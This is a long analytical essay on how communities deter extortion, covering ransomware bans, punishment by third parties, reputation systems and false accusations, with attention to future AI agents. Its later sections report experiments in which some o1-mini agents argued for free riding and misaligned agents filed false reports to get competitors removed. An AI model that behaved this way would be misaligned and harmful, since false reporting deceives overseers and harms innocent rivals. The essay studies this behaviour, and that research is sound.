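Most victims already refuse to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that attackers received about $820 million in 2025 and that fewer than 30% of victims paid, as Zorz (2026) reports in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. The total depends on which digital wallets the company can link to criminals, and the payment rate depends on counting victims who disclose nothing.

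Extortion can be profitable even if few victims pay, because an attack may cost very little compared with the demand. If an attack costs $10,000 and the demand is $1 million, attacks are profitable as long as more than 1% of victims pay. A ban would have to stop nearly all payments to make such attacks unprofitable, unless better defences also made them more expensive.

A ban limited to certain sectors has a better chance of protecting them, because attackers can tell a hospital from a private firm. But they may then attack private firms instead, an objection that James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT made to the British plan. He also warned that the plan would either criminalise desperate victims or leave those who obeyed facing long and expensive disruption. If attackers use automated tools that hit any vulnerable network, hospitals could still suffer attacks and would have one fewer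 way to recover.

The main objection to any ban is that the targets with the strongest reasons to pay will either do so secretly or bear the worst losses. A hospital with good backups can refuse with little disruption, but one without them may have to cancel operations for weeks, harming patients who had no say in its security. Secrecy also helps attackers, because investigators lose the payment trail and an attacker can blackmail a victim again by threatening to reveal the illegal payment. The British reporting duty partly avoids this, since firms outside the ban can report a payment without confessing to an offence. For targets covered by the ban, help with recovery should be in place before it takes effect.

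### Giving the money back

By contrast, the economist Kaushik Basu (2011) argued in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe Should be Treated as Legal* that it should be legal to give harassment bribes. Officials demand these for services that people are already entitled to, such as a tax refund or a licence. Basu would also increase the penalty for taking such a bribe and return the money to the citizen if the official was convicted. Where the law punishes both sides, both want to keep the bribe secret once the citizen has paid. Under Basu's rule, the citizen would have a reason to report it, and an official who expected this would be less likely to ask for a bribe.

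Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, a laboratory experiment in which people played officials and citizens. They found that immunity for citizens could substantially reduce corruption. The effect was weaker when citizens had little to gain financially from reporting, and when officials could retaliate. Retaliation undermines the policy because it gives people a new reason not to report, even though the law no longer punishes them. A laboratory game leaves out much that would matter in practice, such as whether the police are honest and how long a court case takes.

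Basu's rule should suit threats that end when the target pays. A citizen who has received the licence can safely report the official if they never have to meet again, and a family may be able to report kidnappers safely once their relative is home. The rule suits Alice's threat badly because she still has the button after the target pays. Ransomware falls in between, since a victim who has recovered its files may still fear that the attacker will publish a stolen copy.

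An agent could also entrap others by inviting a threat, paying, and then reporting the threatener to collect a reward. Limiting the reward to a refund of the amount paid would remove most of the incentive to do this.

### Organised refusal

Sicilian businesses have tried to make it safer to refuse extortion by refusing together. In 1991, the Mafia killed Libero Grassi, a Palermo clothing manufacturer who had publicly refused to pay protection money (the *pizzo*) with little support from other businesses. Addiopizzo, a movement that young people in Palermo started in 2004, asks businesses to declare publicly that they don't pay, and asks customers to shop at those that have made the declaration.

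Businesses that join a public list of those refusing to pay gain extra customers, which partly compensates them for the risk. Extortionists can also see from the list which businesses are likely to go to the police, and a long list makes it harder to single out one owner as an example. Unlike a ban on paying, the list doesn't punish a shopkeeper who is too frightened to join. But the businesses that join may be those already in the least danger, so a low rate of attacks on members would not prove that membership protects them. Businesses left off the list may also become easier to identify as targets.

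Simulations can separate influences that occur together in real cities. In *Countering Protection Rackets Using Legal and Social Approaches*, Székely, Nardin and Andrighetto (2018) used an agent-based model, in which simulated individuals follow their own rules and respond to one another, to compare tougher policing with campaigns to spread a norm against paying. They found that the two worked best together. That makes sense, because policing lowers the risk of refusing and a norm gives people a reason to refuse even when they could pay safely. How much each contributes depends on assumptions about how quickly norms spread and how readily people act on them, so the model is more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting how well one would work among other agents.

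Future agents could copy this arrangement by trading on better terms with those that refuse threats. It would work best for agents that depend on trade. It would help a target less if the target had few trading partners or held values that others don't share.

### When the harm is vast or irreversible

These rules become much less attractive when a threatener can cause something far worse than financial loss. If Bob believes that refusing would cause suffering a thousand times worse than giving in would, he may accept almost any punishment for paying. A fund can't compensate the beings that suffer, and a refund does little good while the threatener can still carry out the threat.

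A ban must then be judged mainly by how many threats are carried out. Suppose that agents make 1,000 such threats when payment is legal, and that 1% of them, or ten, are carried out because the two sides misjudge each other. If nobody pays under a ban and every threatener carries out its threat, the ban reduces the harm only if it prevents more than 990 of the 1,000 threats from being made.

The kidnapping evidence suggests that deterrence on that scale is unlikely. Even if concessions increase kidnappings by 87%, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, ending them would reduce the number by only 47%. A similar effect here would leave about 535 threats. If one in ten were carried out, there would be more than 50 disasters instead of ten. Agents that want only resources may be easier to deter than terrorists, who can also gain publicity from a refusal. But anyone proposing a ban would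 need strong evidence of this beforehand, because testing a ban would be unsafe.

An exemption for the gravest threats would encourage threateners to make graver ones. It may be better to leave payment legal but require targets to notify the enforcer first. The UK government's ransomware proposals included a payment prevention regime that would have required businesses outside the ban to report an intended payment. The December 2026 announcement didn't mention that requirement. Among powerful agents, advance notice could give an enforcer time to disable the threatener's means of causing harm. The enforcer should do that before trying to recover the payment, because a threatener that loses the money while it can still cause harm has a reason to retaliate.

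## Getting third parties to punish

If Bob can't stop Alice by himself, other agents will have to use their own resources to punish her. An agent that she hasn't threatened might do so because it could be her next target. But punishing her also protects every other potential target, whether or not it helps.

Say ten agents each expect to lose $100 to extortion, and reliable punishment would prevent this at a total cost of $700. Together they would spend $700 to save $1,000, but what each of them gains depends on how many pay:

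| Agents who pay | Each payer's cost | Each payer's net gain | Gain to an agent that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | −$600 | $100 |
| 5 | $140 | −$40 | $100 |
| 7 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 8 | $87.50 | $12.50 | $100 |
| 9 | $77.78 | $22.22 | $100 |
| 10 | $70 | $30 | – |

If all ten share the cost, each comes out $30 ahead. But any one of them could stop paying and keep the full $100 while the other nine kept paying. This is second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the deterrence others provide without sharing the cost of punishment. With two free riders, the other eight still come out ahead. With three, the remaining seven break even, and with four, the remaining six lose money.

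In practice, some agents have more to gain than others. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann expects the agents most vulnerable to extortion to contribute the most. An agent that stood to lose more than $700 would punish threateners even if nobody helped. But a vulnerable agent may be too poor to pay, and Baumann isn't sure that preventing extortion is worth the cost to the average agent.

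### Making free riding unprofitable

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed punishing those who fail to punish, a rule he called a metanorm. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) explains that a metanorm treats a failure to punish as an offence against the whole community. In the example, a fine of more than $70 would give each agent a reason to pay its share if the fine were certain to be imposed.

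But agents also lose something by imposing that fine, so they could free ride on this as well. Axelrod avoided the problem in his simulations by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness, which determined how readily it punished both offenders and bystanders who didn't punish offenders. Real agents may punish extortionists but not bystanders who fail to do so.

Metanorms are also hard to sustain once they have deterred offenders. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024) explain in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* that nobody can tell punishers from free riders when there is no one to punish. Agents that would never punish can then become common by chance, leaving the population open to offenders again. Agents that can read each other's source code might avoid this by checking in advance who would punish.

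Another solution is to punish only when enough others join in. In a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, agents first signal, at a small loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others have signalled too. An agent that finds itself alone bears only that small loss instead of the larger one from punishing. The model also assumes that punishment harms the punishers less as more agents take part, which is plausible if a large group can overwhelm an offender that would fight back against a small one.

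In the example, the ten agents could sign a pledge that takes effect only if at least eight of them join. If exactly eight join, none of them wants to leave, because the pledge would then lapse and the agent that left would lose its $12.50 gain. But it is hard to settle which two will stay out. If the agents announce their decisions in turn, the first two can refuse, knowing that the remaining eight will then do better to join. Every agent therefore wants to refuse first, as in the contests of commitment between threateners and targets. If they all decide at once, there is an equilibrium in which each joins with a probability of about 38%, but the pledge then takes effect less than 1% of the time.

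A pledge that required all ten would give nobody a reason to hold out, since any refusal would cancel it. But it would also give every agent a veto, including one that hoped to make money from extortion. Agents designing a pledge must choose between a lower threshold, which tempts some to stay out, and unanimity, which lets a single agent block the pledge.

In a third approach, pool punishment, agents pay into a fund before anyone commits an offence. This makes free riders easy to identify even when there are no threats, because they haven't paid. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, the fund can punish only once it has a minimum number of contributors, who then share its costs. It fines offenders and may impose a smaller fine on agents that behave well but don't contribute.

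For very large groups, Ishikawa and Fontanari find that a population in which everyone contributes is stable under two conditions. The fine for not contributing must exceed each contributor's share of the cost, and the fine for offenders must exceed that share plus whatever an agent gives up by behaving well. As a rough example, if each share is $70 and an agent could make $700 from extortion, the expected fines must exceed $70 and $770. The second figure includes the $70 share because an extortionist in the model also avoids contributing.

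Starting the fund is difficult because a population in which nobody cooperates is always stable in this model. The first few to contribute would be unable to punish anyone. The model also assumes that nobody can reject the fund's authority, but a powerful agent might. A standing fund also needs someone to run it, and a permanent enforcer may become an extortionist itself.

### How much people punish for strangers

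Some people punish without any of these arrangements. In 2004, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published experiments in which 66 Swiss students played in groups of three. One player had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. The third player had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first, who lost three points for each one spent. A purely selfish third player would spend nothing, but about 60% punished players who gave less than half. Players who gave nothing lost an average of 42 points, which left them with 58, slightly more than the 50 kept by those who shared equally.

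In a version based on the prisoner's dilemma, 46% of observers punished a player who defected when their partner cooperated. The defector lost about 10 points on average, almost exactly what they had gained by defecting. When both players defected, only 21% of observers punished them, and each lost less than 2 points.

Fehr and Fischbacher also compared punishment by victims with punishment by outsiders. For every 10 points a player held back from an equal split, the victim's punishment cost the player about 13.6 points, and an outsider's about 6.2. A single outsider was therefore not enough to deter unfair splits. Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because each game had only one third party. Several outsiders might impose a larger total penalty, or each might leave the punishing to the others.

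Researchers have since disputed whether bystanders punish even this much at their own expense. Fehr and Fischbacher had asked observers to state in advance how they would respond to every possible split, and worried that this might produce weaker emotions than reacting to a real split. In 2013, Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough argued that such methods instead exaggerate punishment, because people overestimate how angry they would be. In their experiment, victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not.

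Willingness to punish also differs greatly between societies. Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* found that people in the Fijian villages of Teci and Dalomo were substantially less willing to punish than American students, both as victims and as third parties. Most of the villagers accepted offers of nothing.

If anger on behalf of strangers is weak, reputation may be a better motive. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) uses language models to recreate an earlier experiment in which people sent more money to partners who had punished selfish behaviour, apparently because they trusted those partners more. In the simulation, 64.8% of people punished a selfish player when others could see their choice, compared with 48.9% in private. These figures are only predictions about humans, but they suggest that publishing a record of who helped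 punish extortionists could encourage helping, because it would earn trust from future trading partners.

### When people punish the wrong side

Giving people the power to punish doesn't guarantee that they will use it against offenders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did best by keeping everything. Players could then anonymously spend a token to take three away from another player.

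In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, people punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, they often punished people who had contributed as much or more. The researchers call this antisocial punishment. Cities' average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens, and were lower where antisocial punishment was more common.

Revenge seems to explain part of the antisocial punishment. In about half the cities, players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were clearly more likely to punish high contributors in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

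An enforcement coalition could face the same problem, since a threatener that has paid a fine may retaliate against agents known to fund enforcement. Paying from a common fund hides who supported a particular penalty, but not who contributes to the fund. Disagreement about the rule is also dangerous, because if some agents regard a demand as extortion and others as a fair bargain, each side may punish the other for punishing wrongly. Agents with very different values therefore need to agree on what counts as extortion before they start funding enforcement.

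### What language-model agents do

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment comparing 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults. Each observer had 10 points and saw how another player had divided 30 points with a third. The observer could pay between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models punished more often than people did, and they punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10. Their decisions also depended less on the cost. One older model, GPT-3.5, punished more often when punishing cost more.

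This may overstate how willing AI agents would be to punish, because the points the models gave up were only a number in a prompt and they had no other use for them. An agent that needed its resources for its own project might be less willing. The two reasoning models were more sensitive than the other two to how many points they had to give up.

Punishment is rarer when agents can reward others instead. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven language-model agents contributed to a common project for 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between a subgroup that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Agents in the subgroup with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding others. Each token spent either took three from another agent or gave it one. In an earlier human experiment with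 the same structure, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models punished between 0 and 0.88 times for every reward.

Rewards worked well for some agents. Those based on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people had. Those based on the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 and chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time. Some of the o1-mini agents argued explicitly for free riding. But rewards are a poor remedy for extortion, because paying a threatener to leave others alone gives it what it wanted.

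It is also unclear whether punishment changes how language models behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that contributions fell over time for only one of eleven models, whereas human contributions usually fall when nobody can punish. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions from Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose, and that adding a punishment stage brought no improvement. If agents already cooperate without punishment, it has little to correct, so these experiments can't show whether it would deter an agent that stood to gain from a threat.

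Agents can also choose rules that leave the cost of enforcement to someone else. In the experiments behind *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents discussed what rules their simulated society should have. Across 30 runs, they never proposed that an agent should pay to punish another. They proposed penalties in about half the runs, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose. This avoids free riding only if the overseer has its own resources.

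Agents can abuse enforcement that takes little effort. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned agents filed false reports in simulated markets where reporting a competitor was enough to have it removed.

### Protecting agents with rare values

Third parties who are willing to punish may do so only when they dislike what the threatener has threatened to do. If Alice threatens Bob by saying she will make animals suffer, everyone else who cares about animals has a reason to help him, but there may be no such people.

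If agents condemn only particular outcomes, a threatener can therefore avoid third-party punishment by threatening something that only one agent cares about. For this reason, Baumann sees special value in a norm against extortion itself, under which agents would punish Alice even if they did not care about animals.

Suppose eight of the ten agents share a value, while the other two each care about something that nobody else does. If the eight punish only threats against their shared value, they pay $87.50 each, and threateners turn to the other two. Either of those two would have to pay the whole $700 to protect itself. If all ten fund a rule against extortion of any kind, and the total cost is still $700, everyone pays $70, so each of the eight saves $17.50 by also protecting values it doesn't share.

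Covering two more agents may cost more, because it means also punishing threateners that target them. The eight are no worse off as long as the total stays below $875. Above that, the two agents with rare values would have to pay more than an equal share or rely on the others' goodwill. An agent with rare values and few resources is in the weakest position, because it can't contribute enough to cover the cost of protecting it.

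The majority has other reasons to help. A threatener that succeeds against the two becomes richer and may be harder to stop when it turns to the eight. Agents also can't be sure that their values will stay common. If agents with new values keep appearing, today's majority may need the general rule later, which is a good reason to agree on it early, before anyone knows whose values will be rare.

Condemning outcomes is still useful. Baumann notes that agents who object only to extortion may not object to a threat made in retaliation. If Alice claims that she is punishing Bob for an earlier wrong, those agents may not intervene. Agents that care about animals would still want to protect the animals, whatever her reason.

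### Dividing a coalition

A threatener can also weaken a coalition by threatening its members one at a time. If it demands $100 from only the first of the ten agents, the other nine have lost nothing so far and may decide that it isn't yet worth paying to punish the threatener. The threatener then moves on to the second agent, and so on.

Waiting makes punishment harder to afford. Once three agents have paid, the remaining seven stand to lose $700, which is exactly what punishment costs. After a fourth has paid, the other six would lose money by resisting. The threatener therefore doesn't have to defeat all ten. It only has to get through the first four before the others act, after which it can collect from the rest. (Agents that have already paid might still help if they expect it to come back for more.)

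The threatener could also promise to spare three of the ten agents if they stay out of the conflict. The other seven would then have to share the cost of resisting among themselves, and would no longer gain by it. The threatener gives up $300 and can still collect $700. The three should be wary, because nothing forces the threatener to keep its promise once the coalition has collapsed, but each may reason that another agent will accept the offer even if it refuses.

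To prevent this, members must commit before the first threat to treating a demand on one as a demand on all. They also need to help the first target quickly. If it expects to wait months while the others discuss what to do, it may prefer to pay. Paying into a fund in advance helps with both problems, because the money is already in the fund and members can't save it by abandoning the target.

### Jefferson's convention against the Barbary powers

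Thomas Jefferson proposed a coalition of this kind in 1786, while he was American minister in Paris. The Barbary powers of North Africa, of which Algiers was the strongest, seized merchant ships and held their crews for ransom. Governments could buy peace with tribute, which the large naval powers could easily afford. Those powers also had some reason to welcome attacks on smaller competitors. Benjamin Franklin had reported a saying among London merchants that if there were no Algiers, it would be worth England's while to build one.

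Jefferson wanted the countries at war with the Barbary powers to force those powers, starting with Algiers, to accept a permanent peace without payment. He thought half a dozen frigates and as many smaller vessels would be enough, with half of them patrolling the coast at any time. Each country would contribute a fixed quota. He suggested it might be better to contribute money and equip a single fleet, because officers from different nations often failed to work together. A council of diplomats would run the operation, with votes in proportion to each country's quota.

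The draft dealt with several of the difficulties above. Any two countries could start the campaign and others could join later, so no single government had a veto. Members would guarantee the peace to one another, so that Algiers couldn't make peace with one member and keep attacking the rest. If two members went to war with each other, the joint campaign would continue.

In his autobiography, Jefferson recalled that Portugal, Naples, Venice, Malta, Denmark and Sweden were favourably disposed. Spain was not ready to join, because it had just made its own expensive treaty with Algiers and didn't want to lose the benefit. The treaty had already separated one of the most important potential members from the rest.

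The plan finally failed because of free riding inside the United States. The other countries expected it to provide a frigate, but Congress couldn't tax and depended on contributions from the states, which often ignored its requests. Congress declined to make a promise it knew it couldn't keep. In 1795, the United States agreed to pay Algiers for peace. A coalition whose members want it to succeed can therefore still fail if one of them can't raise its share at home.

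We can't tell from the failure whether the convention would have worked. Jefferson may have underestimated the force it needed, and some of the governments that approved of the idea might have stopped paying once the patrols began.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has come closer to a working coalition. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets members respond together when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. Possible responses include tariffs and restrictions on services, investment and access to public contracts.

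The rule applies whatever policy the foreign country wants to change. While the EU was considering the law, China restricted trade with Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. Most other members didn't want to adopt Lithuania's policy, but the law would let them defend its right to choose that policy without agreeing with it. A general rule against extortion would similarly protect an agent with rare values.

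No single EU member state can block a finding of coercion. The European Commission investigates, and the member states decide by qualified majority, which normally requires 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If negotiations with the foreign country fail, the Commission can propose countermeasures. These steps protect against hasty accusations, but they can take months, during which the foreign country can pressure individual members.

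The costs of using the instrument would also fall unevenly. When President Trump threatened higher tariffs on European goods in 2025, France urged the EU to prepare the instrument, while Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, warned against a trade war. Simon Harris, Ireland's trade minister, called the instrument the nuclear option. Ireland's economy depends heavily on American technology and drug companies, so it had more to lose than most members from a dispute over services or investment. In July, the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States without using the instrument.

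It was debatable whether those tariffs counted as coercion under the instrument, since they were also meant to raise money and protect American industry. A much clearer case followed in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, until there was a deal for the United States to buy Greenland. President Macron called for the EU to use the instrument, while other leaders wanted to negotiate first. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had decided.

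The possibility of a joint response may have influenced him, but he had other reasons to back down. Financial markets had fallen, and he said he had reached the framework of an agreement on Greenland with the head of NATO. Neither case shows that the instrument deters threats. In the first, members' unequal exposure made them reluctant to use it even though they all faced the tariffs. A threat against a single small member would be a harder test, because the other 26 could avoid the cost of a trade war by leaving that member to settle alone.

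## Establishing who made a threat and preventing false accusations

An enforcer can punish Alice only if someone finds out that she threatened Bob, and a penalty deters her less if she is unlikely to be found out. Other agents also need a reason to believe Bob, since they would be using their own resources to act on his claim. Better information would help with both problems, but threateners use information too, and the right to report an offence can itself be used for extortion.

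### How reputation deters strangers

Agents that will never meet again can still be deterred from cheating each other if others punish on their behalf. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which this works even though each agent knows only its own experience. Cheating spreads by contagion, as an agent that has been cheated starts cheating everyone it meets, and those agents do the same, until cooperation collapses. This deters agents from cheating first, because the collapse would eventually reach them too.

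This would be a terrible way to punish extortion, since nearly all the harm falls on bystanders, and a single mistake can set it off. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, note that Kandori himself considered such a system brittle. They model something more practical. Medieval merchants could sell poor goods at a fair and leave before the buyer noticed, and no state would pursue them abroad. A boycott can keep such merchants honest even if no two of them ever meet twice, but only if each knows how his next partner has behaved. In the model, a private judge, the law merchant, supplies that information without having any power to seize property:

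1. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If either has, they don't trade.
2. If they trade, each can be honest or cheat.
3. A merchant whose partner cheats him can pay to bring a case, but only if he made the inquiry first.
4. The judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the debt, and nobody will trade with him again.

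The third step gives merchants a selfish reason to keep informed about cheats, which they might otherwise leave to others.

Let an honest trade earn each merchant 1, and let cheating an honest partner earn α. An inquiry costs Q, bringing a case costs C, and paying damages of J costs the cheat f(J), which may be more than J because wealth is expensive to transfer. A merchant values a profit from his next trade at δ times the same profit today. The system keeps everyone honest if

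(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The damages must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable and to repay the victim for bringing a case, but low enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose all his future trade. Suppose an honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, an inquiry costs 1/3, a case costs 3, half of any damages paid is lost in transfer, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Future trade is worth 6, and cheating earns a merchant 6 more than trading honestly. The victim needs to receive 3 in damages, which costs the cheat 6, so the damages only just meet all three conditions.

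Historians dispute whether merchants ever relied on such a system. Milgrom and his co-authors had the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries in mind, but *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public authorities enforced contracts there. The model shows that a judge without police could work under certain conditions, but the fairs are doubtful evidence that merchants relied on one.

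Exclusion from trade could also deter some threateners. If Alice expects to gain $700 by threatening Bob, and others are certain to find out, exclusion deters her when her future trade is worth more than $700. It doesn't deter an agent that doesn't need to trade. It is also harder to sustain against a threatener than against a cheat. Merchants lose nothing by avoiding someone who would cheat them, but Alice might extort Bob and deal fairly with everyone else, so her other partners would lose good business by boycotting her.

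### How reputation helps threateners

News of what Alice did to Bob may also frighten her next target. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that this is why extortion is so hard to resist. If an extortionist has twenty targets and one refuses, carrying out the threat pressures the other nineteen to pay. She may even want one to refuse. At Alice's prices, she would spend $500 on the button and collect $19,000 from the rest. Bob's reputation for never paying may not protect him, because Alice would be ruining him to frighten her other targets.

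Armstrong contrasts this with brinkmanship, which he defines as threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side offers better terms. A reputation for wrecking deals is bad for business because future partners can go elsewhere or offer less. Targets of extortion can't avoid the extortionist this way. The distinction blurs when one side has no alternative partner. When a commenter on the essay raised the case of a dominant buyer such as Walmart, Armstrong replied that if small suppliers can't survive without it, refusing to buy from them amounts to a threat to ruin them.

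The incentive to build a reputation also depends on the number of agents on each side. With one threatener and one target, as in the Cold War, neither has an audience to impress. If many threateners face a single target, as when terrorists threaten a government, the target has the stronger reason to build a reputation, since giving in would encourage the others. If there are many of both, each side wants to look stubborn to its own audience, and Armstrong thinks several outcomes could be stable.

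Publishing news of threats can therefore help either side. Suppose that news of Bob's ruin would make each of nineteen other targets 10 percentage points more likely to pay Alice $1,000. The extra payments would be worth $1,900 to her on average, or $1,400 after the $500 cost of pressing the button. She then has a reason to press it unless the publicity also costs her more than $1,400 in fines and lost trade. An enforcer should tell other enforcers and Alice's trading partners immediately, but it may be better to tell everyone else only after punishing her. It should also publicise threats that failed. The amounts that targets paid are better kept private, because they show the next threatener how much to demand. The students in D'Arcangelo and colleagues' experiment tolerated more exploitation when they could see how often a partner had cooperated overall.

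Suppressing the news altogether would work badly. Alice could advertise what she had done herself, and targets who hadn't heard of her couldn't prepare. Her need for publicity is also a weakness, because she can't build a reputation without a name that targets recognise. But that name can be a pseudonym that nobody can trace to her, as ransomware gangs have found.

### Extortion by false report

Once a community punishes whoever its members accuse, an accusation becomes something to threaten people with. Some hosts on Airbnb changed guests' accommodation at the last minute, then deterred requests for refunds by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained. Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, use this case to introduce a model in which such threats destroy cooperation entirely. One client deals with a long series of workers, each of whom appears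 once:

1. The worker decides how much effort to make. He also tells the client which report he will send for each amount she might pay.
2. The client decides what to pay.
3. The worker sends the report he committed to. Later workers see it, but they don't see what he did or what she paid.

If workers couldn't make threats, their reports about a client would support cooperation. The client would pay a worker who had done the job, because he would otherwise report her and later workers would refuse to make an effort for her. She would pay nothing to a worker who had shirked.

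Now suppose that a bad report would cost the client $100 in lost cooperation and that the job costs a worker $60 in effort. The client would pay up to $100 to avoid the report. A worker who demands $99 nets $39 if they do the job and $99 if they don't, so every worker shirks. But then the client has no future cooperation to lose, so bad reports stop mattering and she pays nobody. This outcome, with no work and no pay, is the only equilibrium.

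Barron and Guo call the harshest punishment a worker can trigger his leverage. In their notation, it is

L = δ / (1 − δ) × (the client's highest future payoff − her lowest),

where the two payoffs are the best and worst that his report could bring about. Leverage encourages work only if working increases it. In this model it doesn't, because later workers can't distinguish an honest complaint from a false one.

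The result depends on workers carrying out their threats. Barron and Guo reach similar conclusions when workers bargain with the client over the report or like to keep their word. Workers with a strict preference for telling the truth would not extort. If workers must give something up to commit to a threat, only some will do it, and the client does best with weaker collective punishments than she would otherwise want. These make extortion less tempting but also reduce honest workers' effort.

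A prohibition on extortion would create the same opportunity. If a report that Alice has threatened someone leads to a $1,500 fine half the time, whether or not it is true, anyone can demand up to $750 from her in exchange for not reporting her. Raising the fine to deter real threats also raises the amount they can demand. Refunding alleged victims makes the problem worse, because a false accuser can then profit even if Alice refuses to pay him.

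### Remedies for false reports

In the model, the most reliable remedy is to investigate the accuser's own conduct. Suppose a report harms the client only if an investigation finds that the worker did the job, and the investigation finds this 90% of the time when he did and 10% of the time when he didn't. A worker who does the job can demand about $90 and is left with $30 after accounting for his effort, while one who shirks can demand only $10. With rates of 70% and 30%, he would keep $10 by working and $30 by shirking, so he would shirk. An imperfect investigation is enough in this example if the gap between the two rates exceeds 60 percentage points.

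In a 2019 draft, Barron and Guo point out that workers prefer a flawed investigation to a perfect one, because its errors would still let them extort something. Accusers therefore shouldn't choose the investigator. The client, however, is tempted to fabricate evidence that the worker shirked.

Investigating what the client paid typically doesn't help, because it can't show whether the worker deserved the money. It helps only if the chance of detecting a payment varies with the payment's size in a way that makes the client exactly indifferent between two amounts. Even then, the community must sometimes punish the client when nobody has done anything wrong.

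A direct relationship between the two sides can also help. Suppose that continuing to work together is worth $20 more to each of them if the relationship stays good, and that a bad report costs the client $20 elsewhere. If she refuses to pay a worker who did the job, she loses both amounts, so he can demand $40. If she refuses to pay a shirker, the report costs her $20, but refusing preserves the good relationship, which offsets that loss, so he can extort nothing. The shirker also loses his own $20 from the relationship. A worker therefore gains $60 by doing the job rather than shirking, three times what the relationship is worth, which is the limit that Barron and Guo derive. If the report cost her $100 instead, a worker who did the job could demand $120, but a shirker could demand $80, so the larger penalty wouldn't induce any more work.

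General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, shows what can happen when such relationships are weak. In the 1980s, workers there used the threat of grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use at work, and the plant eventually closed because of low productivity. It later reopened as a joint venture with Toyota and became much more productive with almost the same unionised workforce.

The remedies need to be adapted somewhat for extortion. In the model, the community knows that the client owes money if the worker did the job. A court judging Alice, however, has to find out whether she made a threat at all, so it must investigate her as well as her accuser. Finding that Bob paid her $1,000 would prove little, because he might have been buying a machine. The court also needs to know what he got in return and whether he has demanded anything from her. A long relationship offers no protection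 when the two have never dealt with each other, which will often be true of Alice and her targets.

### Ending retaliation on eBay

In its early years, eBay let buyers and sellers review each other, so sellers could threaten to leave a bad review for any buyer who complained. In May 2008, it stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers, which made it possible to see what happens when one side can no longer retaliate with a bad review.

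Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) measured buyers' satisfaction before and after the change using the detailed ratings that buyers could give besides ordinary feedback. eBay published these ratings only as moving averages, so sellers couldn't tell which buyer had given a low rating and retaliate. The 2013 working paper, *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, reports that buyers' valuations rose significantly, especially for sellers who had been rated poorly before. Sellers did not leave in greater numbers, apparently because those with poor ratings found it easier to improve.

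Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, also found that quality improved, but they attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share. The studies all found that the market improved once sellers could no longer punish complaints, but they differ on how it improved, and a before-and-after comparison of the same market can't rule out every other cause.

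The rule worked by silencing sellers, which was reasonable because buyers had more to fear from sellers than sellers did from buyers. It also took away one way for honest sellers to warn others about dishonest buyers. Among agents that could each be threatener or target, silencing one side would protect some extortionists. The practice of publishing averages is easier to copy. An enforcer could reveal that several agents had accused Alice without naming them, although this would make it harder for her to answer a false accusation.

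### AI agents that abuse reporting

Ye and Steinhardt, in work from July 2026, tested how AI agents use the power to report one another. They built three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- **Social media:** Marketing agents posted about products and competed for the votes of simulated users. Rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies forbade deceptive claims, among other things.
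- **Chatbots:** Pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users voted for the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing:** Agents harvested fish from a shared lake that could collapse. The rules required sustainable practices and honest reporting.

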